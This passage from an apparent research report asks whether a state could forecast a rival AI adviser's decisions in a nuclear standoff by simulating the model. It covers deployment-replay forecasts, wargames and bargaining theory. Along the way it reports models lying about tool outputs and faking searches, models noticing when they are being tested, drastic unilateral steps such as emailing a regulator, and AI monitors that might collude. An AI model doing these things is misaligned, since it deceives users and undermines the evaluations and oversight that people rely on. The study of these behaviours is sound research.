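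Kovařík and colleagues point out that a more capable AI is better both at inventing realistic scenarios and at seeing through them, so it is unclear whether AI will help testers more than it helps the models they test. For now, AI seems better at recognising simulated scenarios than at making them realistic. In a variant of the experiment, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred the simulated transcript 66 per cent of the time even before any refinement, while the much stronger Opus 4.7 did so 3 per cent of the time. A state would presumably use a model closer to Opus in capability.

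Critique refinement makes a simulation more realistic, but it also tends to move it away from the situation the tester wanted to study, because that situation is often what looks unrealistic. With GPT-5.5, the score for keeping to the intended scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73. A could end up with a crisis that passes as real to its copy but no longer includes the standoff A was worried about.

The models also behaved differently in the more realistic simulations. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests buried in routine work, though it had tended to refuse when the harm was obvious. GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, because the extreme situations that had triggered them no longer came up. A tester who used only the cruder simulations would have overestimated how safe Sonnet was and how often GPT-5.5 would take drastic steps in more ordinary circumstances.

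Critique refinement asks the model under test for advice, so A would be asking B's model how to fool it. Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge that a model could exploit this, though they saw no sign of it. They also mention researchers who replay records of real use instead of inventing a setting, which brings awareness close to its ordinary level. But A has no records of B's model advising a president in a missile crisis.

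## How well simulations have predicted real conduct

OpenAI has records of people using its models for everyday chat, though not for missile crises, and has used them to measure how well a simulation predicts a model's later behavior. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave and compared the forecasts with the models' behavior after release.

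### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The main test was GPT-5.4, which followed GPT-5.2 in March 2026. The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with GPT-5.2, after software has removed identifying details.
2. They cut each conversation at one of the user's messages. They keep everything up to that point and throw away the rest, including GPT-5.2's reply.
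3. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply.
4. Graders (copies of GPT-5 with written instructions) check the reply for 20 known kinds of misbehavior. The share of replies that show a given kind is the forecast for it. A separate automated audit looks for kinds that nobody has listed yet.
5. After the release, the same graders check real conversations with GPT-5.4, and the researchers compare the two rates.

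Eleven of the 20 kinds are things the model shouldn't write, such as help with a violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing what a tool returned. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers and any conversation with an attached file.

The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 20 April 2026 and first looked at the real results the next day. By then the model had been in use for weeks, and OpenAI had improved the simulation since making its first forecasts in March. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

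### How close the forecasts came

The table shows four of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
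| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the models. Of the 20 forecasts, 15 were within a factor of two of the real rate and four more were within a factor of four. Lying about tools tripled from one model to the next, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. Calculator hacking also tripled, but the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

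OpenAI's usual method is to give a new model prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Where a rate of forbidden content changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent), against 7 (54 per cent) for the usual method. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual method in 16, a much smaller lead.

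Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs (20 behaviors in each of three models). This is less impressive than it sounds because some of these behaviors are a hundred times as common as others in every version of the model, so any forecast that gets the rough order right will correlate strongly with the real rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from their listed rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that simply repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

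The researchers had predicted in writing that the simulation would beat this "nothing changes" forecast, but it was no better on average by the score they had chosen. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors overall. It was closer for eight of the 11 whose real rate had changed by at least half, but for only three of the nine whose rate had changed less. Most of those smaller changes were too small to be worth forecasting, and there the simulation mainly added errors of its own.

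If state A can see many real decisions of a particular kind that rival state B's model has already made, A may learn as much from that record as from running a copy of the model. A needs the copy most for situations that B's model has never faced.

Forecasting a rate is also different from forecasting a decision. Suppose a model lies about its tools in 200 of 100,000 simulated replies and in 200 of 100,000 real ones. The forecast rate is exactly right, even if the lies occur in completely different kinds of conversation. That is enough for OpenAI, which wants to know how much misbehavior to expect in total. But A wants to predict a single decision by B's model, where errors in opposite directions can't cancel out. OpenAI's method also doesn't show how often individual simulated replies match real ones, because nobody ever gets GPT-5.4's real reply to a message that GPT-5.2 answered.

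### Where the errors came from

Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's old conversations and on GPT-5.4's own real conversations, cut in the same way. This let them divide each error into two parts.

**Environment fidelity error** is the gap between how GPT-5.4 behaves in a simulation of its own conversations and how it behaved in the real ones. Both use the same model and conversations, so the gap comes from the software and tools around the model.

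**Prefix fidelity error** is the difference between how GPT-5.4 behaves in simulation on the old conversations and how it behaves in simulation on its own conversations. The prefix is the part of the conversation that the researchers keep. The software is the same in both cases, and only the conversations differ.

The two parts multiply to give the full error:

real rate / forecast = (real rate / simulated rate on own conversations) × (simulated rate on own conversations / forecast)

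They can also partly cancel, if one factor is above 1 and the other below.

The simulation's estimate for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers had thought that old conversations might be the bigger problem. They suspect that the main cause was an ordinary engineering problem, which OpenAI has since corrected. The simulation produced replies through a different software pipeline from the one that serves ChatGPT's users.

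OpenAI regards this as good news, because it can fix its own software more easily than it can foresee what users will type, but it is rather worrying for A. OpenAI built the model, holds the weights and runs the servers, and it still reproduced the model's surroundings so inaccurately that it missed a behavior almost entirely. A would be reconstructing B's system from outside. Even if A had stolen the scaffold, it might not notice that a setting on B's servers was different, and it would have no real decisions to check its simulation against.

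The small prefix error also depends on having real, recent conversations with much the same users, which OpenAI had and A doesn't. Sheahan, one of the lead researchers, and Carroll tried the method with less suitable material in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026). They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. About two thirds of the conversations in their sample contained no more than two messages from the user, and 3 per cent were just a greeting.

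Forecasts based on WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations, were better than one might expect. According to Williams and colleagues, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the forecasts correctly picked the better of two models 64 per cent of the time. Sheahan and Carroll found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although the old conversations contained nothing like it. But six of the behaviors involve tools or long tasks, and the errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the others. An AI adviser that searches databases and reads radar reports all week is much more like those six cases than like a short chat.

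### Tools and tests

Tools are hard to simulate because their outputs depend on the state of the world. If a model calls a tool to open a file, the simulation has to supply a file. OpenAI couldn't run an unreleased model on live systems, because the model might do the damage that the test was supposed to predict.

So the researchers had GPT-5.4 invent the tool outputs. They took about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff and had a newer model, GPT-5.5, continue them. A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, then saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first the simulated version fooled it only 11.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the inventing model four kinds of help:

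- the original session, so that a repeated request would get the same result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time
- a database of past requests to tools and what came back
- permission to look things up on the network without changing anything

With all four, the simulation fooled the judge 49.5 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean the judge couldn't tell the difference. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, the simulated rates of misbehavior were also close to the real ones.

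This shows that someone with enough access can build realistic tools. But B's crisis hasn't happened yet, so A has no original session to copy. A might steal a database of old radar reports and use it to make the new ones look right, but it would still have to decide what the radar detects.

The replayed conversations also largely avoided the problem of models noticing tests. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.2 was asked to sort conversations into real use and evaluations, it labeled as evaluations 5.4 per cent of the real conversations, 5.1 per cent of the simulated ones and at least 98.9 per cent of the company's traditional tests. In its private reasoning, GPT-5.2 considered how it was being overseen in about 0.1 per cent of real conversations and in 62 to 76 per cent of tests of its honesty and obedience. On every such measure, the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6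 of the rate in real ones.

For these results, Williams and colleagues cut each conversation at one point and had the model write a single reply. Early experiments with several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. That is plausible for chat, where most of the context comes from the user, but it is weak evidence about a week-long crisis in which every answer changes what happens next.

OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a million simulated ones. The audit for unlisted misbehavior has a similar limit, though it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release if OpenAI had been running it then. A could use such an audit to search its own runs for conduct it hadn't thought to check for.

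### From the simulated rate to the real one

The same model can behave quite differently from one week to the next. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behavior varied more while one model was in use than it changed when the next model arrived. This is partly because OpenAI edits its system prompts, and presumably also because users' requests change.

There is a limit to how far such changes can move an unchanged model. The inequality below is a standard one in probability, but its application to A's problem is this report's own. Let h(c) be the chance that B's model holds its missiles when it receives context c. Let p_S(c) be how often c comes up in A's simulations, and p_R(c) the chance that a real crisis produces it. The rates of holding are then

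simulated rate = Σ p_S(c) × h(c)

real rate = Σ p_R(c) × h(c)

where Σ means adding up over all possible contexts. The total variation distance between the two distributions of contexts is

d = ½ Σ |p_R(c) − p_S(c)|

It is 0 if every context is equally likely in both settings and 1 if the two settings have no context in common. It also equals the largest gap between the chances that the two distributions give to any one group of contexts. The real and simulated rates can differ by at most d:

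|real rate − simulated rate| ≤ d

Because h(c) is the same in both lines, the rates can differ only if some contexts are more common in reality than in simulation. The gap is largest when the model always holds in those contexts and never holds in the others.

In the earlier example, the president may forbid withdrawing first. The model holds in 95 per cent of runs with that order and in 5 per cent without it. If A includes the order in 10 per cent of its briefings but the real chance of the order being given is 30 per cent, d is 20 percentage points. The simulated rate of holding is 14 per cent and the real rate is 32 per cent, so the gap is 18 points, just inside the limit.

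Now suppose A writes 1,000 different briefings, runs the copy once on each, and it never holds. If the true simulated rate were 0.3 per cent, a clean result like this would happen only about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.997 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is about 0.05. A can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the simulated rate is below 0.3 per cent. (Sheahan and Carroll do the same calculation for 100,000 conversations and get 0.003 per cent.) But all A can conclude about the real crisis is

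real rate ≤ 0.3% + d

The table shows how much room this leaves for d, given the match rates that A needs when its possible loss is large.

| Possible loss compared with gain | Highest rate of holding A can accept | Room left for d after 1,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.1% | 8.8 points |
| 100 times | 1.0% | 0.7 points |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | none |

A can easily shrink the first term by doing more runs. After 10,000 clean runs it is 0.03 per cent, which leaves a little room even in the last row. More runs do not reduce d. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the real file contains something missing from all of A's briefings, such as a memo about a secret weapon, then d is at least 2 points and A cannot meet the last two rows.

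Nobody can measure d for a crisis that hasn't happened, because p_R is unknown. OpenAI doesn't know p_R before a release either, but a few weeks afterward it has hundreds of thousands of real conversations and can compare the predicted and actual rates directly.

The bound is also a worst case, and it is sometimes useless. Long conversations almost never repeat word for word, so if every different text counts as a different context, d is close to 1 even for OpenAI, whose forecasts were mostly decent. To get a useful value, A has to group the briefings that B's model would treat alike, and it would still have to guess how likely each group is in a real crisis.

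OpenAI's small errors don't show that its method is accurate enough for A, because the behaviors it forecast were very rare and holding missiles in a standoff may not be. The miss on calculator hacking was 0.03 percentage points, and the largest miss for GPT-5.4, on fabricated facts, was about 0.2. Both would fit in the second row of the table, but a forecast of zero for all 20 behaviors would also have been within about 0.3 points every time.

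### What the Pentagon's games foresaw about Vietnam

Governments simulated crises with human players long before language models existed. Their best-known success is the Sigma series, which the Pentagon ran from 1962 to 1967 to explore a war in Vietnam. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* covers one of these games, played over four days in April 1964 by three teams of about 15 players. Some players in the series were the officials who would make the real decisions, including McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser.

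*The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, by two researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution (Schneider and Ganz, 2024), describes how consistent the games' results were. The American team kept trying to bomb North Vietnam into giving up, and kept failing. The first game, in 1962, ended with the warning that if American troops went in, "they will be there for some time". According to the Hoover Institution, which has the records of six of the games, players foresaw when the bombing would begin and when marines would land at Da Nang. They also foresaw that the war could take as many as 500,000 troops and that Americans would turn against it.

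A war game in the late summer of 1964 tested whether bombing would persuade Hanoi to stop. General Earle Wheeler, one of the most senior American officers, led the team that played North Vietnam. His team responded to the bombing by sending more troops south, according to the official who ran the study, whose account Kempster (1985) reports in *1964 U.S. WAR GAME AN ACCURATE FORECAST OF FAILURE IN VIETNAM*. Washington began sustained bombing a few months later, and Hanoi responded much as Wheeler's team had.

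So American officials predicted a rival's conduct by putting themselves in its place, without a copy of anyone. That should count as some evidence that simulations can predict real conduct. I would put less weight on the dates and troop numbers, because people picked them out after the war, and neither Schneider and Ganz nor the Hoover Institution lists what the games got wrong. The repeated finding about bombing is more convincing, but the six games weren't independent confirmations, because they were all about one war and drew on the same circle of officials.

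The results also depended on umpires, who decided what each side's moves achieved. Air Force General Curtis LeMay complained that the games gave too little weight to airpower. He was wrong about the war, but it was fair to question the method, because bombing would fail in the game if the umpires already believed it wouldn't work.

Bundy and Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, dismissed the games too, and the government went ahead with the bombing. It is unclear whether President Johnson knew the games' results. Kempster writes that he probably read those of the 1964 study, while Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results went further than McNamara. The decision to bomb allowed events to bear out the games' warning, which nobody could have shown was right if Johnson had heeded it and stayed out. A's forecast is hard to verify for the same reason, since A means to act on it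 and B will react to what A does.

### Students who beat the game theorists

In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) measured how often this kind of role-playing correctly predicts real decisions. Green took eight real disputes, disguised the names, and gave people a short list of possible outcomes for each. Some students guessed the outcome, while others played the parties and argued until they reached a decision. Twenty-three game theory experts also made forecasts.

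| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Picking at random | 28% |
| Students guessing | 31% |
| Game theorists | 31% |
| Students playing the parties | 62% |

The people Green asked beforehand expected the game theorists to do best. Game theorists with more experience did no better than the others, and neither did those who spent longer on the problem. There is no sign that any of them built a formal model, so the study didn't quite test game theory itself. Apparently it is hard to work out in your head how two parties will react to each other, and easier to have two groups of people act it out.

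Only one of the eight disputes was between states. In 1975 Syria was filling a reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, which cut off much of Iraq's water. Iraq threatened to bomb the dam, both armies gathered at the border, and Saudi Arabia mediated. In nine of ten groups of students, Syria agreed to release more water, as it really did. Six of eight game theorists also predicted this outcome.

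Green got better results by taking the most common outcome over several runs, which was right for seven of the eight disputes (87.5 per cent). This is still slightly below the 90.9 per cent that A needs if its possible loss is ten times its gain. With only eight disputes, the true accuracy could easily be little more than half.

The test was also easier than A's problem because Green drew up the list of outcomes for six of the eight disputes after they were over. The players chose among three to six options that were sure to include roughly what happened. Someone forecasting a live crisis has to think of the right option first.

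Armstrong (2001) recommends in *Role Playing* that players resemble the people they represent and that the exercise match the real situation in key respects. Students did well even though they are not much like the rulers of Iraq and Syria in 1975. Perhaps the conflict left the two sides so little choice that it hardly mattered who played them.

### Nuclear games without nuclear wars

Who plays seems to matter when nuclear weapons are involved. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) studied the records of American wargames to find out why senior officials decided against nuclear attacks. In *Article Review 120*, Ludvik (2019) summarizes and criticizes the evidence, which comes from 26 games between 1958 and 1972. Players mentioned the fear of retaliation in 12 games, the lack of any military need in nine, damage to their country's reputation in eight and ethical objections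 in only three. The officials were much more cautious than Stanford students who played similar games in the 1960s.

A's copy of B's model is the same player whose decision A wants to predict. Researchers who want to know what a president would do lack this advantage. They have to rely on similar people, such as Pauly's officials, and students turn out to be a poor substitute.

The officials' restraint matches the record since 1945, in which no leader has used a nuclear weapon in war. But anyone could have made the same forecast without a wargame by assuming that nothing would change. To improve on that forecast, a wargame would have to distinguish crises in which leaders would use nuclear weapons from those in which they wouldn't, and every crisis since 1945 has been of the second kind.

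Ludvik adds that it is often unclear how tempting the weapons were. The available summary of one game describes its scenario only as a "Poland crisis". If the game resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO did not intervene, it is unsurprising that the players did not use nuclear weapons. Another game is more informative because its designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive as possible, and the players still didn't see how using them would stop further attacks. Ludvik also finds about a quarter of Pauly's classifications of the players' reasons debatable.

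Some participants thought the games were lifelike. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon official John McNaughton, who had recently taken part in games that Thomas Schelling designed, said that "this crisis sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". His testimony is valuable because he had seen both, but he was describing how the crisis felt and unfolded, not a prediction that had come true.

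Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) argue in *Wargaming for International Relations research* that the main strength of wargames is ecological validity, the extent to which people behave in a test as they do in the real world. Unlike surveys, games can make real officials respond to each other and live with the results of their earlier moves. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, accepts most of this but points out that games can be more realistic than surveys and still not be realistic enough. Players know that an attack in a game does no real damage.

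Tecott also questions the advice that designers should aim for "realism, not prediction". She argues that if a game shows what makes leaders escalate, it should improve our estimates of when they will. That seems right if the estimates are about tendencies. A game might show that leaders escalate more often when their allies are watching, but still not reliably predict whether a leader will escalate in a particular crisis. Schneider said at the Hoover Institution's event on Sigma that people shouldn't judge a game by whether it predicted the future.

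No game reproduces the pressure of a real crisis, either. Anderson (2022), in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations*, quotes Robert Kennedy's recollection that the strain of October 1962 was too much for some of the president's advisers. This matters less for A's simulation than for a human game, because pressure can reach B's model only through its context. But the people who write that context and act on the model's advice will feel that pressure, and A is not simulating them.

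Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between language models, like Payne's, should not be treated as wargames, because they provide evidence about models and not about the people who would fight a nuclear war. That is a serious limitation for most military planners, but evidence about models is what A needs, at least where B does what its model recommends.

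One suggested reason models escalate so readily is that they learn from public material. Governments publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because threats have to be credible, and express their doubts in private. If that explanation is correct, a copy that reads only A's imitation of B's files may be more aggressive than the real model, which might have the minutes of a meeting where B's generals admitted they would never carry out the threat.

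### Many small decisions and a few large ones

The table compares how much reality each kind of simulation has had to face.

| Simulation | Real outcomes available | Record |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's replayed conversations | 60 measured rates, from hundreds of thousands of conversations per model | Median error of 1.5 times, with one miss of 21 times for GPT-5.4 |
| Green's role-playing | 8 disputes | 62% of runs correct |
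| Sigma games | 1 war | Right about the failure of bombing; wrong forecasts not counted |
| Nuclear wargames | No nuclear wars | Agrees with non-use, as would a guess |

The main advantage of OpenAI's method over a good wargame is that the company can find out when its predictions are wrong, though they are not obviously more accurate. After the method missed calculator hacking, OpenAI ran the model again on its own conversations, traced most of the error to the software and fixed it. When a wargame and a war turn out differently, researchers can't rerun the war to learn whether the fault lay with the players, the scenario or the umpires. The wargame may even have been a good forecast, if the outcome it predicted had a 70 per cent chance of happening and didn't happen.

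To predict how B's model would act in a crisis, A can run that same model as often as it likes, as OpenAI can. But such a crisis is as rare as the ones in the wargames, so A would learn how far off its prediction was only from the crisis itself.

A could try to get around this by testing its forecasts on smaller incidents. If B uses the same model to respond to fishing disputes and stray aircraft, A could forecast each response and record whether it was right. After a few hundred incidents, A would know how often its forecasts were right, and it could look for the causes of its mistakes, as OpenAI did. This record would help A predict B's response to the next fishing dispute. But it would be a poor guide to B's decisions about missiles if B's model behaved differently at higher stakes, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in Payne's games.

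## Which side could supply the real situation

Even if A had correctly forecast how B's model would handle a hundred fishing disputes, A would still need the right briefing to forecast its decision in the missile standoff. Neither state can write that briefing alone. B has most of the documents, but some of the relevant information is in A's files, and some of the relevant events haven't happened yet.

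| | Examples from the missile standoff |
|---|---|
| **Only A knows** | Whether it plans to strike missiles on the road; which of B's secrets its spies have found; what it wrote in its simulated briefings |
| **Only B knows** | The president's orders to the model; weapons A hasn't detected; what B's spies report about A; how often the president overrules the model |
| **Both know** | The model's weights and scaffold; treaties and public statements; messages that certainly arrived; launchers visible from space |
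| **Neither knows** | What will happen before the decision; whether an officer will disobey; what a third state will do; which of their shared beliefs are wrong |

B's model will mostly read what B knows, whether or not A knows it too. Suppose A has a secret plan to strike B's missiles once they are on the road. The plan belongs in the simulated briefing only if B's spies have found it, and only B knows whether they have. If they haven't, A can spoil its simulation by including the plan, even though the plan is real.

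Nobody can supply what neither state knows, however willing both are to share.

### A writes the briefing alone

So far A has written the briefing by itself, using the public record, its own intelligence and its guesses about B's orders. It then runs the model to estimate the chance that it pulls back under each guess. Neither state has to reveal anything, but the forecast is only as good as A's guesses.

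This arrangement is also a problem for B, because A has promised to do whatever the copy does but also chooses what the copy reads. A could write a briefing so alarming that the copy holds, then hold its missiles and say that it had kept its promise. If B has pulled back, A gets 4 and B gets 0. B therefore has little reason to rely on A's promise unless it can see the briefing.

### B hands over its own briefing

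B could instead give A the file that B's model will read. If the file is genuine, A could feed it to the copy and get a choice based on B's real orders and intelligence. But A has no way to check that the file is genuine, and B has a good reason to falsify it.

Fearon (1995) explains in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why states in this position so often fail to inform each other. War harms both sides, so there is nearly always some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. They could find it if each knew how strong the other was and how much it cared about the dispute. But each can get a better deal by exaggerating both.

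In Fearon's model, one state decides how much of a disputed territory to take, and the other then accepts this or goes to war. Letting the second state first announce how willing it is to fight doesn't change the risk of war. If the first state took less after a tough announcement, every opponent would make one, including those that would never fight. The first state therefore learns nothing from the announcement and ignores it.

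B's briefing has the same defect. If A pulls back whenever the copy does, B wants the copy to pull back, so B will send the same reassuring file whether it plans to hold or pull back. B also has the model, so it can test drafts until it finds one that makes the copy pull back every time.

Honest states have this problem too. On 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but German leaders knew that Russia would have said the same if it were bluffing. Three days earlier their foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Meanwhile, Germany's chancellor was hiding how strongly Germany backed Austria, so he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. The British foreign secretary may not have realized until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning.

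Japan faced a different difficulty in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan could not persuade Russia by announcing that its army was better than Russia thought, because Russia had no reason to believe it. It also could not explain how it planned to win, because that would have made winning less likely. Similarly, an honest B might have a file that would persuade A but be unable to show it.

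Fearon's theory leaves some room for honesty. States that deal with each other often enough, in similar enough situations, can build a reputation for it. A state can also back up its statement, for instance by mobilizing troops or by making a public promise that would hurt its leader politically if broken. B's president could publish the orders given to the model, and would then face embarrassment at home for changing them. But a signal is convincing only if a less determined state would not want to send it, and military signals often work by creating a real risk of war.

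A could ask to check the briefing against B's files. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why B would probably refuse. Inspections must reveal enough to detect cheating, but not so much that the other side learns how to win a war, and in many disputes no level of inspection meets both conditions. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it was not hiding weapons, because it feared that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might have revealed how weak its forces were.

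A crisis file is close to the worst case for inspection, because A's inspectors would have to read all of it to be sure that B had left nothing out. They would see the details of any weapons A had not detected and the terms B would settle for.

### Both sides contribute

A and B could instead combine their papers and watch the model decide. This deals with the guesswork, but each side learns some of the other's secrets, and either can still leave something out. The combined file would also include material that B's real model won't normally read, such as A's war plans, so the joint run is faithful only if both states agree to give the real model the same file.

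*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries that need to share information but can't do so safely. Country 1 offers to split a territory, but doesn't know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 would lose more from a sneak attack on the wrong place than it would gain from one on the right place, so at even odds it attacks neither. Inspectors who came to assess the army would also find the weak point.

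A strong country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out. If country 1 thinks country 2 is unlikely to have a strong army, it makes an offer that only a weak country would accept, and the two go to war. Country 2 could have proved its strength, but doing so would have left it worse off.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution makes disclosure depend on what the other side has committed to do. Each country submits a device, such as a computer program, that can respond to the other's device. Country 2's device reveals its secrets only if country 1's device is committed to the agreed split and to leaving the weak point alone. If country 1 submits anything else, country 2's device reveals nothing and punishes it.

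They prove that devices like these can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player, given what it privately knows, at least as much as it could get if the others punished it without telling it their secrets. In the example, that includes a peaceful split based on country 2's true strength. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Players can withhold information but can't disclose anything false.
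- They start with the same odds for each possible set of secrets.
- They can all condition their moves on a random signal that they trust.
- The devices can recognize each other, and they do what they are committed to do.

For A and B, the ban on false disclosure is the hardest assumption to meet. Inspectors can count an army, but nobody can certify that a crisis file contains every memo the president will forward to the model. The assumption of shared odds is also hard to meet, because A can't assign odds to a weapon it has never thought of. DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an ideal and say that today's institutions and AI systems lack the transparency and ability to commit that it requires.

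They also turn the devices into programs that simulate each other, extending the ε-grounded program. A cheat can exploit these programs slightly. If the highest payoff in the game is 4 and ε is 1 per cent, the cheat gains at most about 0.08 points by their formula.

Even perfect simulation can do harm when cooperation depends on one side's privacy. In an example by Kovařík and colleagues, one player invites another to start a business, which would be worth 100 to each. The second player then puts the profits in an account with a four-letter password. If the first player guesses it and takes the money, she gets 200 and her partner gets −10. If she guesses wrong, she goes to jail and gets −999.

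There are 456,976 possible passwords, and a guess would be worth making only if she were about 92 per cent sure of it. Without simulation she never guesses, and the business goes ahead. If she could easily simulate her partner choosing a password, she would steal the money. Her partner expects this and turns down the invitation, so both would be better off if simulation were too difficult to be worth using.

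B's missiles are safe for the same reason as the money. But if B's model also decides where to hide the launchers, A can run the copy to see where it would hide them. B could choose the sites at random, so that the copy would reveal at most the probability of each site. But if A's simulations threaten B's ability to survive an attack, B may prefer to stay out of any arrangement that improves those simulations.

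### A sealed computer

Sharing a program can reveal the secrets in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore suggest that both sides put copies of their AIs in a secure box. Inside, the copies can read each other's code in full, but they report only decisions to the outside. If a copy tries to send out something that the other side refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. A neutral country could do a similar job with people it trusts. Kovarik and colleagues mention that cryptography might let the players run a simulation jointly, so that nobody would learn anything if one of them departed from its part.

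For the missile standoff, both states' files would go into the box, and a single result would come out: "pull back" or "hold".

Even a one-word answer can reveal secrets if A can ask again. A could change its own messages between runs, threatening B's northern base in one and its southern base in the next, to see which threat alters the model's choice. Each answer can cut the possibilities in half, so 20 answers could be enough to identify one possibility among a million. The two sides would have to agree on the number of runs beforehand, and perhaps have the box do a thousand runs and report only whether the model pulled back often enough.

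*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) raises the same concern about monitoring AI development. Better analysis helps a monitor detect cheating, but it also lets the monitor infer more from harmless-looking data, including old data it has stored. Daley wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side verify what they collected. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile state.

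How much information should the box release? Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, treat this as something a designer can choose. In their model, each program acts on a belief about the other program instead of reading its full code. At one extreme the belief identifies the other program exactly, and at the other it reveals nothing, which leaves the players with the ordinary game. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. More cooperation also emerged when successful programs were allowed to spread. (They regard this partly as a danger, since AI systems that are supposed to check each other might collude.)

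But that information has to be about what the other side will really do. The sealed box can keep B's file secret, but it can't verify that the file is true. If B puts a peaceful briefing in the box and gives its real model a warlike one, the box will correctly report how the model responds to the wrong briefing. A neutral country would have the same problem unless B let that country's officials see everything that reached the real model.

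### When the result becomes part of the situation

Suppose A somehow gets B's true file, runs the copy, and sees it pull back. If B finds out, the file is out of date, because B's model can now read that its copy pulled back and that A has promised to do the same. A would have to add this to the file and run the copy again, which might change the result.

Let x be the share of runs in which the copy pulled back, as stated in the briefing. Let g(x) be the chance that the model pulls back after reading that figure. The briefing is accurate only if

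g(x) = x

Whether such an x exists depends on how the model reacts to the forecast. Here are four possibilities:

| How the model reacts | g(x) | Consistent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores the forecast | 0.9 for every x | 90% |
| It pulls back less often the more A expects it to | 0.9 − 0.5x | 60% |
| It does whatever A expects | 1 if x is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0% and 100% |
| It takes advantage of a confident A | 0.05 if x is at least 0.9, otherwise 0.95 | None |

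A model that ignores the forecast causes no trouble. With the second model, A can find the answer by repeatedly giving the copy its last answer as the new forecast. If A starts by telling the copy that nobody expects it to pull back, successive rounds give 90, 45, 67.5 and 56 per cent, and eventually settle at 60. The third model has two consistent forecasts, and A can make either come true by announcing it, so A is influencing B's model more than predicting it. With the fourth, the answer alternates between 95 and 5 per cent forever.

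If the model's reaction changes smoothly as x changes, there is always at least one consistent forecast. But it may be close to 50 per cent, and A would then learn very little from it.

In the missile game, a model that simply maximizes B's points always holds once it has read the result. A's move is settled by then, and holding earns B 1 more point either way, so the only consistent forecast is that B holds.

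Kovařík and colleagues reach the same conclusion about two AI agents that watch a simulation of themselves playing the Prisoner's Dilemma before they play it for real. An agent that has just watched the simulation knows that it is no longer in one, so nothing it does now can affect the other's choice, and both agents defect. Their paper on AI testing models a good test as one in which the deployed AI can't remember having already passed. Giving B's model the result of the simulation is like letting it remember.

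Kovarik and colleagues fix the problem by nesting the simulations. The simulated agents first watch a simulation of their own, whose agents watch another, and so on. At each level there is a small chance, say 1 per cent, that the device stops simulating and the agents have to act immediately. Watching a simulation then no longer proves that an agent is real. Each agent can pull back if everyone in the simulations it has seen did so, and hold otherwise.

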